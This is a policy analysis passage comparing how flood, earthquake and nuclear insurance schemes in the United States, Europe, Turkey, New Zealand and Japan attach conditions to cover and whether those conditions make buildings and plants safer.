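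*The Distributional Impact of FEMA's Community Rating System* (2024) finds that the transfers between communities add or subtract no more than 0.3% of income for 95% of households. The largest discounts, however, tend to go to the places with the highest flood risk. Gourevitch and Pinter worry that the discounts encourage building on floodplains by making it cheaper to live there, and suggest giving the money to local governments for flood protection instead.

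### Who goes without cover

Most exposed property remains uninsured despite the purchase mandate. According to a 2024 Congressional Budget Office report cited in *InsurAgent* (2025), the federal programme covered only 18% of properties in mapped flood zones and 4% of those outside. Estimates for homeowners in the mapped zones are also below 60%, but they are higher than the federal figure, probably because they count different properties and include private policies.

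Some of this is because the mandate leaves out anyone without a mortgage. Enforcement is also weak. Lenders must make sure that a borrower keeps her policy for the life of the loan, but she may let it lapse after the first year, and a lender that has sold the loan may not notice. Citizens, Florida's state-backed property insurer, requires its customers to carry flood insurance as well. When the state recently moved many of them to private companies, ending that requirement for them, a good number probably dropped their flood cover, according to Claims Journal's *Without Citizens Policies, Floridians Likely Dropped Flood Coverage at the Worst Time* (2026).

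The maps decide who has to buy insurance and which houses must meet the building rules, so an error in a map weakens both requirements. A house just outside the mapped flood zone may be in as much danger as one inside, and in many places the maps are out of date or don't account for flooding from heavy rain. Insurance Business' *Flood insurance is vanishing where the water is rising fastest* (2026) reports that properties at severe risk outnumber federal policies by more than three to one. The gap is widest in poorer inland communities that the maps leave out.

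### Low prices, repeated floods and debt

Congress has asked FEMA to keep flood insurance affordable and the programme solvent. It has also told FEMA to charge some owners less than their risk warrants, without funding the difference. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the programme's expected shortfall at about $0.7bn a year.

By March 2026 the programme owed the Treasury $22.525bn, according to Horn, even though Congress had cancelled $16bn of debt. Congress always meant the programme to borrow after an extreme flood and repay later, so debt alone wouldn't prove that premiums were too low. But FEMA concluded in 2024 that it could not repay the debt within ten years. In October 2023 interest came to about $1.7m a day, or some $620m a year, which is more than an eighth of the $4.6bn the programme now collects from policyholders.

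Houses that flood repeatedly account for a significant share of the claims. A private insurer would refuse to insure such a house again or insist that the owner raise it. FEMA can refuse cover only if a state or community has declared the property in violation of its floodplain rules. Most FEMA policies include up to $30,000 to help an owner meet current building standards after serious damage, but raising an existing house generally costs more. Some owners of repeatedly flooded houses can't claim the money because their communities have no rule requiring improvements to such houses.

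Grants used to fill part of the gap. Congress provided $700m a year from 2022 to 2026 for a programme that pays to raise, move or demolish flood-prone buildings. Horn found that FEMA had awarded no new money from it for 2024, 2025 or 2026.

Risk Rating 2.0 was meant to match premiums to risk, and about two-thirds of premiums rose in its first year. But the law limits increases to 18% a year for a main home and 25% for most other properties. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, estimated that 95% of policies might not reach the full price until 2037.

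The cap makes the change bearable for the owner, but it also delays her reward for reducing the risk. Suppose she pays $1,000 for a policy whose full price is $3,000. If her premium rises 18% a year, it reaches the full price in the seventh year. Raising her boiler and wiring now might lower the full price to $2,500, but her premium would still rise by 18% a year for the first five years, just as it would have without the work. She would save nothing until the sixth year, so an owner who looks only five years ahead would see no discount.

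Even capped price increases have led some people to drop their insurance. CBS News' *As risk rises, costly coverage causes thousands of Texans drop flood insurance* reports that Texas lost 45,000 policies in a year, a fall of 7%. Several senators want to restore the old prices, arguing that the new ones are shrinking the pool. That would probably bring back some customers, but it would also increase deficits and weaken the incentive to build in safer places. Zoe Middleton of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues in the same article that the real problem is people's ability to pay, and that Congress should address it directly.

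### A programme on short extensions

Congress has not given the programme a long-term authorisation since 2017. Hemenway (2026), in *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December*, counts 36 short extensions, the latest expiring on the night of 11 December 2026. According to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, lawmakers had not agreed by the end of November on the wider funding bill that would normally include another extension, though a further stopgap looked likely.

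When the National Flood Insurance Program's authorization lapses, existing policies stay in force, but FEMA cannot sell new policies or renew expiring ones, and its borrowing limit falls from $30.425bn to $1bn. Borrowers subject to the purchase mandate can then buy only private cover, and lenders may make loans without flood insurance. The authorization lapsed for 43 days in the autumn of 2025.

The future of the Community Rating System is also uncertain. Horn cited reports that FEMA had cancelled the contract for administering it in March 2026, and at least one community described the system as inactive. FEMA denied in a press statement that it planned to pause or end the system, and promised that discounts and new enrolments would continue while it simplified the rules.

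In May 2026 a council that President Trump had set up to review FEMA recommended keeping Risk Rating 2.0 and moving policies to private insurers willing to take them. The Congressional Research Service warns that insurers would choose the policies whose premiums already cover the risk and leave FEMA with the houses at greatest risk. FEMA would also have less influence over building. Towns accept its building rules because their residents want federal cover, and residents would care less about losing that cover if they could buy private policies.

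### Britain, France and Switzerland

Some European schemes have dealt with the same conflict by giving up risk-based prices for households, at least for a time, and looking for other ways to encourage prevention.

| Scheme | Who must insure | What the price of flood cover depends on | Main link to prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most mortgage borrowers in mapped flood zones | The risk to the house, with capped yearly increases | Local building rules and community discounts |
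| Britain (Flood Re) | Nobody by law, though mortgage lenders usually insist on buildings cover | For homes in the scheme, mainly the property-tax band | No help for new homes, and money for resilient repairs |
| France | Anyone who insures property | A fixed percentage of the property premium | Local prevention plans |
| Switzerland (19 of 26 cantons) | Owners of buildings | Largely the insured value and type of building | The insurer advises on and helps pay for protection |

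Flood Re is a reinsurer that the British government and the insurance industry set up in 2016. A household buys an ordinary home insurance policy, and its insurer can pass the flood risk to Flood Re for a fixed price. For the most exposed homes, that price is too low to cover the risk, and a levy on all home insurers pays the difference. Households at low risk of flooding therefore help pay for those at high risk, although the charge doesn't appear on their bills.

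Flood Re excludes homes built since 2009, so that developers cannot count on cheap insurance when they build on a floodplain. The scheme is due to close in 2039, when insurers should return to prices that reflect the risk. That gives the country over two decades to make existing houses safer, but Flood Re gives owners little reason to do so, because it charges the same whether or not a house has been flood-proofed. Since 2022 it has allowed participating insurers to spend up to £10,000 beyond the cost of ordinary repairs on measures such as flood doors and raised sockets. This helps owners who could not afford the work themselves, but only after a flood.

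France's 1982 scheme adds natural-disaster cover to every property insurance policy, and cover is nearly universal. Everyone pays the same percentage surcharge, even if they live beside a river. The surcharge on home insurance was 12% for many years and rose to 20% in 2025. Private insurers sell the policies, and a state-owned reinsurer with an unlimited government guarantee backs them.

Since the price cannot discourage building in dangerous places, the French state relies on local risk-prevention plans, which restrict construction there. An insurer may refuse disaster cover for a building put up in breach of a plan. For about two decades, the state also raised the deductible to as much as four times the usual amount in places that had repeated disasters but no plan. A household could then have to pay €1,520 instead of the normal €380. Households could not draw up a plan themselves and could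 only press their mayor and the state's local representative to do so. A reform passed in 2021 ended this penalty for households.

In 19 of Switzerland's 26 cantons, a public insurer has a monopoly on insuring buildings against fire and natural hazards, and owners must buy its cover. Many of these insurers help finance fire brigades, comment on building applications and pay part of the cost of protecting a house. Private companies compete in the other seven cantons. The economist Gebhard Kirchgässner compared the two groups in *On the Efficiency of a Public Insurance Monopoly* (2007) and found that premiums and damage were both lower under the monopolies.

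One likely explanation is that a monopoly keeps its customers. If it pays for a flood barrier today, it will still be insuring the house when the barrier prevents damage in 15 years, whereas a private insurer with competitors may have lost the customer by then. Kunreuther's long-term policies would give private insurers some of the same incentive. The Swiss comparison is weaker evidence for floods alone, because the cover includes fire and several of the seven cantons with private insurers are Alpine and face different hazards from cantons on the central plateau. With so few cantons, it is also hard to separate the effect of the monopoly from the effects of other differences between them.

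The Swiss insurers can charge nearly flat prices and still reduce losses because they inspect, advise and pay for protection themselves. France and Britain also keep cover affordable by having safer households subsidise riskier ones, but neither gives owners much financial reason to protect their houses before a flood. The American programme now calculates prices that would give owners such a reason, but it delays charging those prices to many households.

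A government can make cover affordable without hiding the risk if it pays the subsidy separately, as Kunreuther has proposed for low-income households. The owner whose full premium is $3,000 could receive a fixed grant of $2,000 and still pay $1,000, as she does under the cap. But if she lowered the full premium to $2,500, she would save $500 in the first year instead of waiting until the sixth. The grants would appear in the government's budget each year, and legislators may find that harder to vote for than a debt to the Treasury.

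## What have earthquake insurance schemes required, and have buildings become safer?

Earthquakes kill mostly by bringing down buildings, and an engineer can check in advance whether a building has the columns, steel and foundations its design calls for. That should make it easier to attach conditions to earthquake insurance than to most other kinds. Turkey's compulsory scheme has had such conditions for years. On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes struck the country's south-east about nine hours apart, and by the official count more than 200,000 buildings collapsed or were heavily damaged, according to Duvar English's *Erdoğan expresses regret over zoning amnesties after collapsed buildings*.

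### Who must buy in Turkey, and who does

Turkey set up its scheme after the Marmara earthquake of August 1999. A public body, the Turkish Catastrophe Insurance Pool (DASK in Turkish), sold its first policy in September 2000. Under DASK's *Catastrophe Insurance Law No. 6305* (2012), owners of most private homes must buy the pool's cover and renew it every year. Insurance companies and their agents sell the policies for a commission, while the pool carries the risk and passes part of it to reinsurers abroad. The law exempts villagers' homes. According to teaching material from Ankara University, this is partly because villagers have low incomes and partly because no municipality inspects their buildings.

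The state checks for a policy when an owner transfers a home at the land registry, and when someone opens or takes over a water or electricity account. Banks also require a policy for a mortgage, and renew it themselves if the borrower doesn't. But an owner who has no mortgage and doesn't move can let her policy lapse after a year without facing another check.

When the earthquakes struck, 55.4% of Turkish homes had the cover, but only 48.4% in the ten provinces first counted as affected, according to SteelRadar. Sales then jumped, and Daily Sabah's *Insurance-covered house numbers surge in Türkiye after quakes* (2023) reports about 800,000 additional policies by late April. But *Transition of compulsory earthquake insurance policy to compulsory disaster insurance policy* (2024), by Bahar, a manager at the pool, put the national share at only about 56% in the autumn of 2024, which suggests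 that many buyers had dropped their cover. In the affected provinces the share had reached 57% by February 2025, though Middle East Insurance Review's *Türkiye* (2025) quotes the head of a large insurer as saying that renewals were below expectations.

The latest national figure is 58.5%, from Magnaval (2026), in *TURKIYE*. It is probably a little too high, because it divides the number of policies by 20.032 million homes, the same total used in 2023, and Turkey has built many homes since then.

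The pool paid 39.1bn lira on 527,863 claims from the 2023 earthquakes, according to the World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes' *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover* (2026). At the early-2023 exchange rate of about 19 lira to the dollar, that was roughly $2bn, or $3,900 a claim. (Recent reports give less than $900m because the lira has since lost more than half its value.) The pool paid quickly, completing almost 95% of claims within eight months, according to Bahar. But the earthquakes did over $100bn of direct damage, and all insurers together covered only 5–6% of it, according to a vice-president of the Turkish insurers' association at a meeting described by Magnaval. Some homes were uninsured, and the pool's policy excludes contents and commercial buildings. Until the end of 2023, it also limited payment for a home to 640,000 lira, or about $34,000.

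### What the Turkish price depends on

Premiums vary by location and type of building. At the rates and rebuilding costs in DASK's *Compulsory Earthquake Insurance Tariff and Instruction* (2025), a 100-square-metre concrete flat cost 2,469 lira a year to insure in November 2025 in the most dangerous of seven risk groups, and 637 lira in the safest. The pool adds 10% if the building was licensed before 2000 and another 10% if it has eight or more floors above the ground floor. It takes off 10% for three floors or fewer.

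Anyone can look up these features without visiting the building, which keeps the policy cheap to sell but makes the price a poor guide to whether a particular building will stand. Two blocks of the same height and age on the same street cost the same to insure, even if the contractor for one of them left out half the steel.

The tariff has no discount for strengthening a building. The surcharge for older buildings depends on the year of the licence, so it remains after a retrofit. A discount would achieve little at these prices anyway. The surcharge on the flat in the most dangerous group is about $6 a year, and the whole premium is less than $60. If strengthening the block cost each owner $5,000, waiving the whole premium would take more than 80 years to cover it. Owners would also need their neighbours to agree to the work.

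Bahar expects the pool's planned multi-hazard policy to encourage precautions, because its flood and landslide premiums will follow local risk. But the pool has calculated that risk by neighbourhood, so an owner who protects her own building would pay the same as before. Turkish officials planned to introduce the policy in 2026, but in June of that year the pool was still selling earthquake cover.

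### A condition that nobody had to inspect

Since the price does so little to encourage safer buildings, any pressure has to come from the pool's right to refuse cover. On paper, its rules are strict. The pool may decline a building that breaks planning law or departs from its approved design, and it must decline one if it finds that somebody has weakened the structure. DASK's *CEI Information and Warnings* also excludes buildings that no engineer worked on and those that the authorities have condemned. An owner also loses the payout if alterations that weakened the structure caused the damage.

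The law does not require an engineer to visit a building before the pool insures it. The pool must send the authorities a list of the weakened buildings it finds, but it can list only buildings that somebody has examined. The law also limits the pool to spending its income on a list of permitted uses, which includes claims, reinsurance, research and advertising but not grants for strengthening buildings.

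The people selling the policies had no reason to inspect buildings either. On a new policy in Istanbul, the pool pays the insurer a commission of 12.5%, or about $7 on the flat in the most dangerous group. An engineer's visit would cost many times that, and the agent would lose the sale if the engineer found a missing column. If nobody inspected the building and it collapsed, the pool would bear the loss.

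The pool had a more respectable reason to be lenient. It was meant to pay people quickly after an earthquake and to relieve the government of part of the bill, and a strict inspection rule would have worked against both aims. Turkey's urbanisation ministry acknowledged in 2018 that half the country's structures broke the building regulations, according to Duvar English's *2019 video of Erdoğan praising zoning amnesty in quake-hit province goes viral*. If the pool had turned away every unlawful building, it might have had to refuse millions of households the cover that the law obliged them to buy, and those households would have been the most likely to need it.

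It could have relied on the state's own building inspections, but these had a similar weakness. Turkey leaves much of the work to private inspection firms, and until the end of 2018 a building's owner could choose the firm. An article on Mondaq describes how this led to close commercial ties between inspectors and contractors. An inspector who rejected too many buildings could expect to lose customers. Since January 2019 an electronic system has assigned the firms instead. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it came too late for nearly all the buildings standing in 2023. Temizel and Aladağ (2025), in *Root-cause analysis of building inspection firm-based problems*, still find that weak enforcement of the inspection law makes buildings less safe structurally.

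### The amnesty of 2018

Turkey also legalised buildings it knew to be irregular. Esin's *Zoning Peace* (2018) explains that a law of May 2018 let owners buy a registration certificate for buildings put up before the end of 2017 without a licence or in breach of one. The certificate cancelled fines and demolition orders but did not certify that the building was safe. Mondaq's *Recent developments on zoning peace* notes that the rules made earthquake resistance the owner's responsibility.

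About 10 million people had applied by the end of 2018. The state issued more than 3 million certificates, including 294,166 in the ten provinces that the earthquakes later hit, according to figures from an Istanbul city official that LSE (2023) reproduces.

One of those certificates covered the Trend Garden Residence, a seven-floor block of serviced apartments in Malatya. *Before fatal collapse, Turkish building had skirted code thanks to Erdogan policy* (Gauthier-Villars and Thomas, 2023) reports that its owners had remodelled it extensively without the necessary permits and then registered it under the amnesty, and that it collapsed in the first earthquake, killing 29 people.

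The totals do not show whether the amnesty caused most of the destruction, because a building can be sound or badly built whether or not it complied with zoning and licensing rules. To measure the effect, researchers would need to match the certificates with the damage records and compare buildings of similar age, height and distance from the fault. But the amnesty did weaken the insurance conditions. Cancelling demolition orders removed one of the pool's grounds for excluding a building, even though nobody had strengthened the structure. President Erdoğan said in March 2023 that the country could no longer consider such amnesties.

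The pool's last chance to enforce its conditions came when owners claimed. Its rule on alterations works like the German warranties for backflow valves, but an assessor can still inspect a valve after a flood. After a collapse, the assessor would have to establish from rubble that somebody had removed a column and that the building would otherwise have stood. Owners can also be penalised under the rule for changes they didn't make, because the owner of a fourth-floor flat may not know what a shopkeeper did to the ground floor. The pool received some 600,000 claims and paid all but about 70,000. Some of the unpaid claims may have been refused because of unlawful alterations, but damage below the 2% deductible could account for many of them.

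### New Zealand and Japan

Turkey modelled its pool on schemes in New Zealand and California, according to GDPC's *Turkey* (2013). New Zealand has largely solved the problem of low take-up by automatically giving public cover to anyone who buys fire insurance for a home. More than nine in ten homes have this cover, which is provided by a body now called the Natural Hazards Commission. Owners all pay a levy at the same rate per dollar of cover, regardless of where the house is, how it is built or what ground it stands on.

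The scheme therefore paid for a very large share of the damage when earthquakes hit Canterbury in 2010 and 2011. It received more than 460,000 claims, which used up a fund of about NZ$6bn. But the levy gave owners no reason to strengthen their houses beforehand. The reforms that followed kept the levy's flat rate and dealt mainly with money and claims handling. The government tripled the rate in 2012 and later raised the limit on a home from NZ$100,000 to NZ$300,000. Private insurers now handle claims on the commission's behalf.

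Canterbury also showed that paying for building work does not guarantee its quality. The commission ran a programme that repaired tens of thousands of houses, many without the building consent that would have required a council inspection. When the government examined about 100 repaired homes in 2015, roughly a third of the structural repairs did not meet the building code.

In Japan, earthquake insurance is an optional addition to a fire policy, and about 70% of people who buy fire cover take it. The government reinsures the risk. Premiums depend on the prefecture and the type of construction, with discounts based on the building's official seismic grade. The discount is 10% for Grade 1, which meets the legal minimum; 30% for Grade 2, which withstands forces 1.25 times as strong; and 50% for Grade 3, which withstands forces 1.5 times as strong.

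The insurer can give these discounts without inspecting the house because the owner submits a certificate from a registered body that assessed the design and construction. Builders often obtain a certificate anyway to help sell the house.

Stronger houses survive earthquakes better. After the 2016 Kumamoto earthquakes, Japanese government researchers surveyed wooden houses in the worst-hit part of the town of Mashiki. About 28% of those built before the 1981 building code had collapsed, compared with 9% of those built between 1981 and 2000 and 2% of later ones. None of the 16 Grade 3 houses had more than minor damage. This is good evidence that the code and the grades make houses safer, though 16 houses is a very small sample. It doesn't show that the insurance discount persuaded anyone to build to Grade 3, because buyers may have wanted a safer house or the cheaper mortgage that can come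 with it.

Certificates can also be false. In 2005 it emerged that a Japanese architect, Hidetsugu Aneha, had falsified the structural calculations for dozens of buildings. Private inspection companies, which competed for developers' business much as the Turkish firms did, had approved many of them.

### Paying for a retrofit in California

California requires insurers that sell homeowners policies to offer earthquake cover as well, but owners may refuse it. Because of this duty, most insurers restricted sales of ordinary homeowners policies after the 1994 Northridge earthquake to avoid taking on more earthquake risk. The state responded by creating the California Earthquake Authority, a publicly managed insurer that sells cover through private companies. Only a little over one in ten Californian homeowners now has earthquake insurance. Many find it expensive, and deductibles run from 5%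 to 25% of the insured value.

The Authority takes up to 25% off the premium for an older house if a licensed contractor, engineer or architect confirms that it has been suitably retrofitted. This usually involves bolting the timber frame to its foundation and bracing the short walls of the crawl space with plywood. If the work costs $5,000 and the premium is $1,000, the largest discount is $250 a year, just enough to pay the interest on a $5,000 loan at 5%. The large majority of owners have no policy and so get no discount.

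A grant programme offers some of those owners up to $3,000 towards the same work, whether or not they have earthquake insurance. With the grant, the insured owner in the example would still have to pay $2,000, which her discount would repay in ten to eleven years at 5%. The programme has paid for more than 20,000 retrofits since 2013, out of more than a million older houses that could need one.

That count overstates what the grants achieved if some owners would have done the work anyway. When too many people apply, the programme chooses among them at random, so comparing winners with losers would be a fair test of the grants' effect. If, for example, 60% of the winners and 20% of the losers retrofitted their houses within three years, the grant would have caused 40 retrofits for every 100 offers.

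The California programme also gives owners a reason to have the work inspected. They must get a building permit, and they receive the money only after the local inspector has approved the finished work. Under the Turkish pool, by contrast, an owner with an unlawful extra floor had a strong reason to avoid inspection. The California inspector works for the city, so he loses no business by refusing approval.

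One inspection is enough to verify that a wall is braced, because it stays braced until somebody cuts into it, whereas a developer can change software overnight. The $3,000 grant, and any discount that follows, can be based on that inspection for decades. Few safety measures are so cheap to verify, yet Turkey failed to verify them because almost everyone who could have ordered an inspection stood to lose from it.

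## How does compulsory insurance for nuclear power work?

Compulsory insurance for American nuclear plants dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which is also the model for some of the mandates proposed for AI developers. The regulator, the plant's liability insurer and a body run by the industry all inspect each plant. Under Turkey's compulsory earthquake insurance, by contrast, a flat can be covered for decades without a visit from an engineer. Such close inspection of nuclear plants is practical because there are fewer than a hundred reactors, and insurers and operators have a reason to do it because a severe accident at any reactor would cost the insurers and every other operator a great deal.

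### Why utilities and insurers held back

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, but few utilities wanted a reactor they could not insure. Butler (1959), in *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, explains that insurers found the risk difficult because they had no earlier accidents to go by, utilities wanted very high coverage limits, and radiation injuries could produce claims years later. He also complains that the public feared radiation far more than it feared cars, which made the size of future claims harder to guess.

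A government study of March 1957 estimated that the worst accident it considered could kill 3,400 people and cause $7bn of property damage. It gave no reliable probability for such an accident. An insurer that knows only the largest possible loss can decide how much it is willing to lose but cannot calculate a premium. Insurers therefore formed pools and together offered $60m of liability cover for a reactor, less than 1% of the property damage the study estimated.

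Congress wanted money to be available for victims and feared that the cost of insuring against an extraordinary liability would stop the industry from developing, according to U.S. *Senate Report 109-99*. The Act required operators of large reactors to buy the $60m of private cover. The government provided another $500m at low rates, and the Act capped total claims at the combined $560m.

In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with a retrospective premium, which every operator pays after one of them has an accident. Congress has extended the Price-Anderson Act several times since. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, recommended an extension of only ten years in 2021 because companies were about to build new kinds of reactor. In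 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

### Who pays after an accident

A private liability policy pays out first. Since January 2024 a reactor of more than 100 megawatts has needed $500m of cover, up from $450m, according to the American Nuclear Society. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of American insurers and reinsurers.

If claims exceed $500m, each operator owes up to $158m for every reactor it has in the scheme, wherever the accident happened. The NRC counts 95 reactors in the scheme, including a closed one at San Onofre in California. Operators pay in yearly instalments of at most about $24.7m per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take seven years. The NRC raises the $158m maximum with inflation at least every five years. It was $121.3m in 2013, according to World Nuclear News' *US nuclear liability premiums adjusted*.

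If that is still not enough, the operators owe a surcharge of 5%, or $7.9m per reactor.

| Source of money | Amount per reactor | Total for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private policy on the damaged reactor | $500m | $0.50bn |
| Retrospective premium from 95 reactors | $158m | $15.01bn |
| Surcharge on the same reactors | $7.9m | $0.75bn |
| All three | | about $16.3bn |

Above this amount, the operators owe nothing. Congress has committed to considering whether victims need further disaster relief, but it has not promised any particular sum, so these reactors no longer have a public backstop in the usual sense. Victims may also have to wait, because once payments pass 15% of the available funds, or roughly $2.4bn, a federal court must approve a plan that sets priorities among the claims, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*.

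The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 led to payments far below these amounts. Much of one reactor's core melted, but little radiation escaped. ANI and its members settled the main damage claims for $25m and eventually paid about $71m in total, including legal costs. The policy limit at the time was $140m. Some of the claims arose from the evacuation, and the policies still allow for such claims. The master policy in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, counts the loss of use of an evacuated house as property damage even if the house was only possibly contaminated.

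The owner itself lost far more. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1bn, and the owner's property insurance paid only $300m. The NRC later made property insurance compulsory too. Operators must now normally carry at least $1.06bn of it per site, and after a serious accident the money goes first to making the reactor safe and decontaminating it.

The Fukushima accident would have exhausted the American liability scheme several times over. In December 2023 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the 2011 accident at ¥23.4tn. About ¥8tn of that was for dismantling the plant, leaving ¥15.4tn for compensation, decontamination and the storage of contaminated soil. At 150 yen to the dollar, this is about $103bn, more than six times the $16.3bn available under the American scheme. The comparison is rough, because an American court might define the losses differently and the number of people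 living near a plant varies widely.

Operators would also have to raise most of the $16.3bn after an accident. Federal rules require them to show that they could pay a year's instalments, which gives some protection against default by a subsidiary that owns little besides a single reactor. But if American regulators shut every reactor after an accident, as Japan did for a time after Fukushima, operators would lose their income just as their instalments fell due.

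### Whose insurance pays

If a faulty valve caused an accident, the operator, the valve's manufacturer and the engineering firm that chose the valve might all be at fault. If each needed its own insurance for a nuclear accident, the same insurers could have to pay under several policies at once, and the companies would spend years suing one another.

Many countries avoid this by making the operator the only party that victims can sue. The United States reaches a similar result through the insurance contract. Victims can still sue the manufacturer, but the operator's nuclear cover pays on behalf of anyone who is liable. Lawyers call both arrangements channelling. Channelling lets insurers see their total exposure at each plant, so the pool can offer a higher limit. It also relieves the manufacturer of liability for its valve, so the operator and the regulator have to check the valve's quality.

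Strict liability, which holds operators liable even if they took reasonable care, is another part of the nuclear model described in Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). In the United States, however, operators and insurers give up the reasonable-care defence only if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The NRC declined to do so after Three Mile Island, so victims had to rely on ordinary state law.

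### What the insurer's engineers do

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) has engineers who follow a plant through design, construction and operation. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, they gather information for pricing, recommend ways to make losses rarer and smaller, and help investigate claims. An older paper, *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure*, describes periodic inspections that concentrate on a plant's programmes and management. The pool was worried at the time about claims over routine radiation exposure at work, which it considered an increasingly realistic source of loss. Insurers look first at the losses they may have to pay for, which are not necessarily the accidents that would harm society most.

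The inspections feed into an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the plant's base premium. Gudgel's *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022) compared this factor with NRC reports and with a safety index from the industry's own inspectorate. Trout reports that the factor correlated with both. This is useful because insurers in most of the flood and earthquake schemes knew very little about how well a particular building would hold up.

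The correlation between the engineers' ratings and the NRC's doesn't show that the engineers discovered anything new. They can read the NRC's reports before they visit, and if they copied its judgments, the correlation would be perfect. A better test would be whether, among plants with the same NRC score, those the engineers rate poorly have more trouble later.

The correlation also doesn't show that the surcharge changes what operators do. Suppose a plant pays $1m a year for its liability policy and a poor rating adds 20%. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, so the $200,000 surcharge equals five hours of lost revenue. An operator would fix a fault that might shut the plant for a week even if the insurer never noticed it. Gudgel's later article, *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (2023), also presents evidence that premiums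 are related to measures of safety, but this could be because safer plants get cheaper insurance rather than because insurance makes plants safer.

In theory, ANI's power to refuse cover matters more, because a reactor cannot legally run without the policy and no other pool sells it. But that also makes refusal a drastic step, and the NRC can close an unsafe plant directly.

### Why operators inspect one another

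The retrospective premium gives an operator very little reason to make its own plant safer. Suppose each of the 95 reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up all the scheme's money. After any such accident, the operator of one reactor would owe $165.9m, including the surcharge, so its expected cost is about $1.6m a year. Only about $17,000 of that comes from the risk at its own reactor. A precaution that halved this risk would save the operator about $8,000 a year in retrospective premiums, and would save the other operators about $780,000 a year in total.

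So an operator has much more reason to care about other operators' precautions than its premium gives it to take its own. The risk of losing its plant and income is usually a stronger reason to be careful than the premium. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up two bodies that could act on operators' shared interest in one another's precautions.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual owned by the operators it insures. It began by paying for replacement electricity when an accident shut a reactor, and now also covers damage to the plants. Its early policies let it call on members for up to five times their annual premium if its funds ran short. NEIL requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares good practice. This is the strictest form of conditional cover, because an operator that refuses the inspections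 cannot have the policy.

INPO keeps most of its findings private, which may make operators more candid, but it can report them to a utility's board and the NRC. Trout describes a case in which it sent both a record of warnings that managers had not heeded, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The plant was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which the NRC had already ordered to shut in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, so the managers were already in serious trouble with the regulator when INPO put pressure on them.

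Devanney points out in *Why is INPO far more effective* that INPO belongs to the operators, not the insurers. He says a plant's dues are about as large as its liability premium, and criticises INPO as a costly monopoly with no reason to balance safety against expense. That criticism is also a reason not to give the insurance policy all the credit for INPO's work. The operators wanted to avoid another accident partly because it could turn the public against every plant and bring tighter regulation.

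### Did the insurers price the risk well?

Trout argues that nuclear insurers priced their risk successfully with little loss data. His main evidence is a study that found that premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had estimated one core melt in every 20,000 reactor-years. Trout cites a 1992 NRC analysis of actual events as showing that the insurers were more accurate.

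The original study is by Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*. They wanted to know what it would cost to insure against an accident that closed a plant for good, and looked to existing premiums for a probability. Leaving out refunds and investment income, their calculation was

*P* = *R* · *F* · (1 − *N*) / *S*

Here *R* is the yearly premium, *N* the share of it spent on expenses, *F* the share of losses that comes from major accidents and *S* the average cost of a major accident to the insurer. The average liability premium was $380,000, and expenses took 30%. With *F* at 99% and *S* between $73m and $92.5m, the yearly probability of a major accident is between 1 in 277 and about 1 in 350. After adjustments for refunds and interest, and a similar calculation for property insurance, the final estimate was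 about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 750 and 1 in 200.

But these were the premiums for 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. By then the country's commercial light-water reactors had run for 517 reactor-years, or 416 without the small early plants, with one accident of this kind. Anyone could have reached a figure near 1 in 400 from that count. The accident also affected two of the other numbers. *F* is so high because all other reactor-related liability claims together had cost less than $350,000, and *S* is an average over major losses from $25m, the size of the Three Mile Island settlement, to the $160m policy limit. The study is therefore poor evidence that insurers had foreseen the risk before the accident.

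Earlier premiums are a fairer test. Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, describes a similar calculation that Herbert Denenberg, then Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, made in 1973 for a licensing hearing on Three Mile Island. For cover between $40m and $95m, insurers charged $1,000 a year per $1m, a rate on line (premium divided by limit) of 0.1%. Expenses took 42% of the premium, leaving $580 for claims, which implies a loss of that size once in about 1,700 reactor-years. The higher rates for the lower slices of cover imply a $25m loss about once in 1,060 reactor-years.

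The accident came after roughly 500 reactor-years. If the true rate had been 1 in 1,060, the chance of at least one such loss by then would have been about 38%, so the accident was consistent with the insurers' price. Wood calculates that the Reactor Safety Study implied a rate of 1 in 33,000 for an accident that costly, which would make the chance only 1.5%. One accident is not enough to establish a rate, but it makes the government's figure hard to believe.

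The price may not reflect how likely insurers thought an accident was. Denenberg's method assumes that they charged only for expected claims and expenses. If they also charged for bearing an unusual risk, or made extra profit because the pool had little competition, they thought accidents were rarer than 1 in 1,700. Wood also quotes the pool's general manager as saying that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1m of cover, so the price may have been the minimum insurers would accept for any risk of this size.

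Chernick and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison with 1 in 20,000. The Reactor Safety Study estimated how often a core would melt, and that most meltdowns would do less than $1m of damage to other people's property. Insurers also pay for evacuations and lost business, so an accident that released little radiation could still be expensive for them. But this doesn't easily explain such a wide gap. Even if every core melt had cost the insurers their full $160m limit, the study's probability would have justified a premium of about $12,700, and they charged $380,000.

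Since 1981, however, American commercial reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt. A rate of 1 in 400 reactor-years would have produced about ten. Either the plants became much safer or the premiums were much too high, and probably both.

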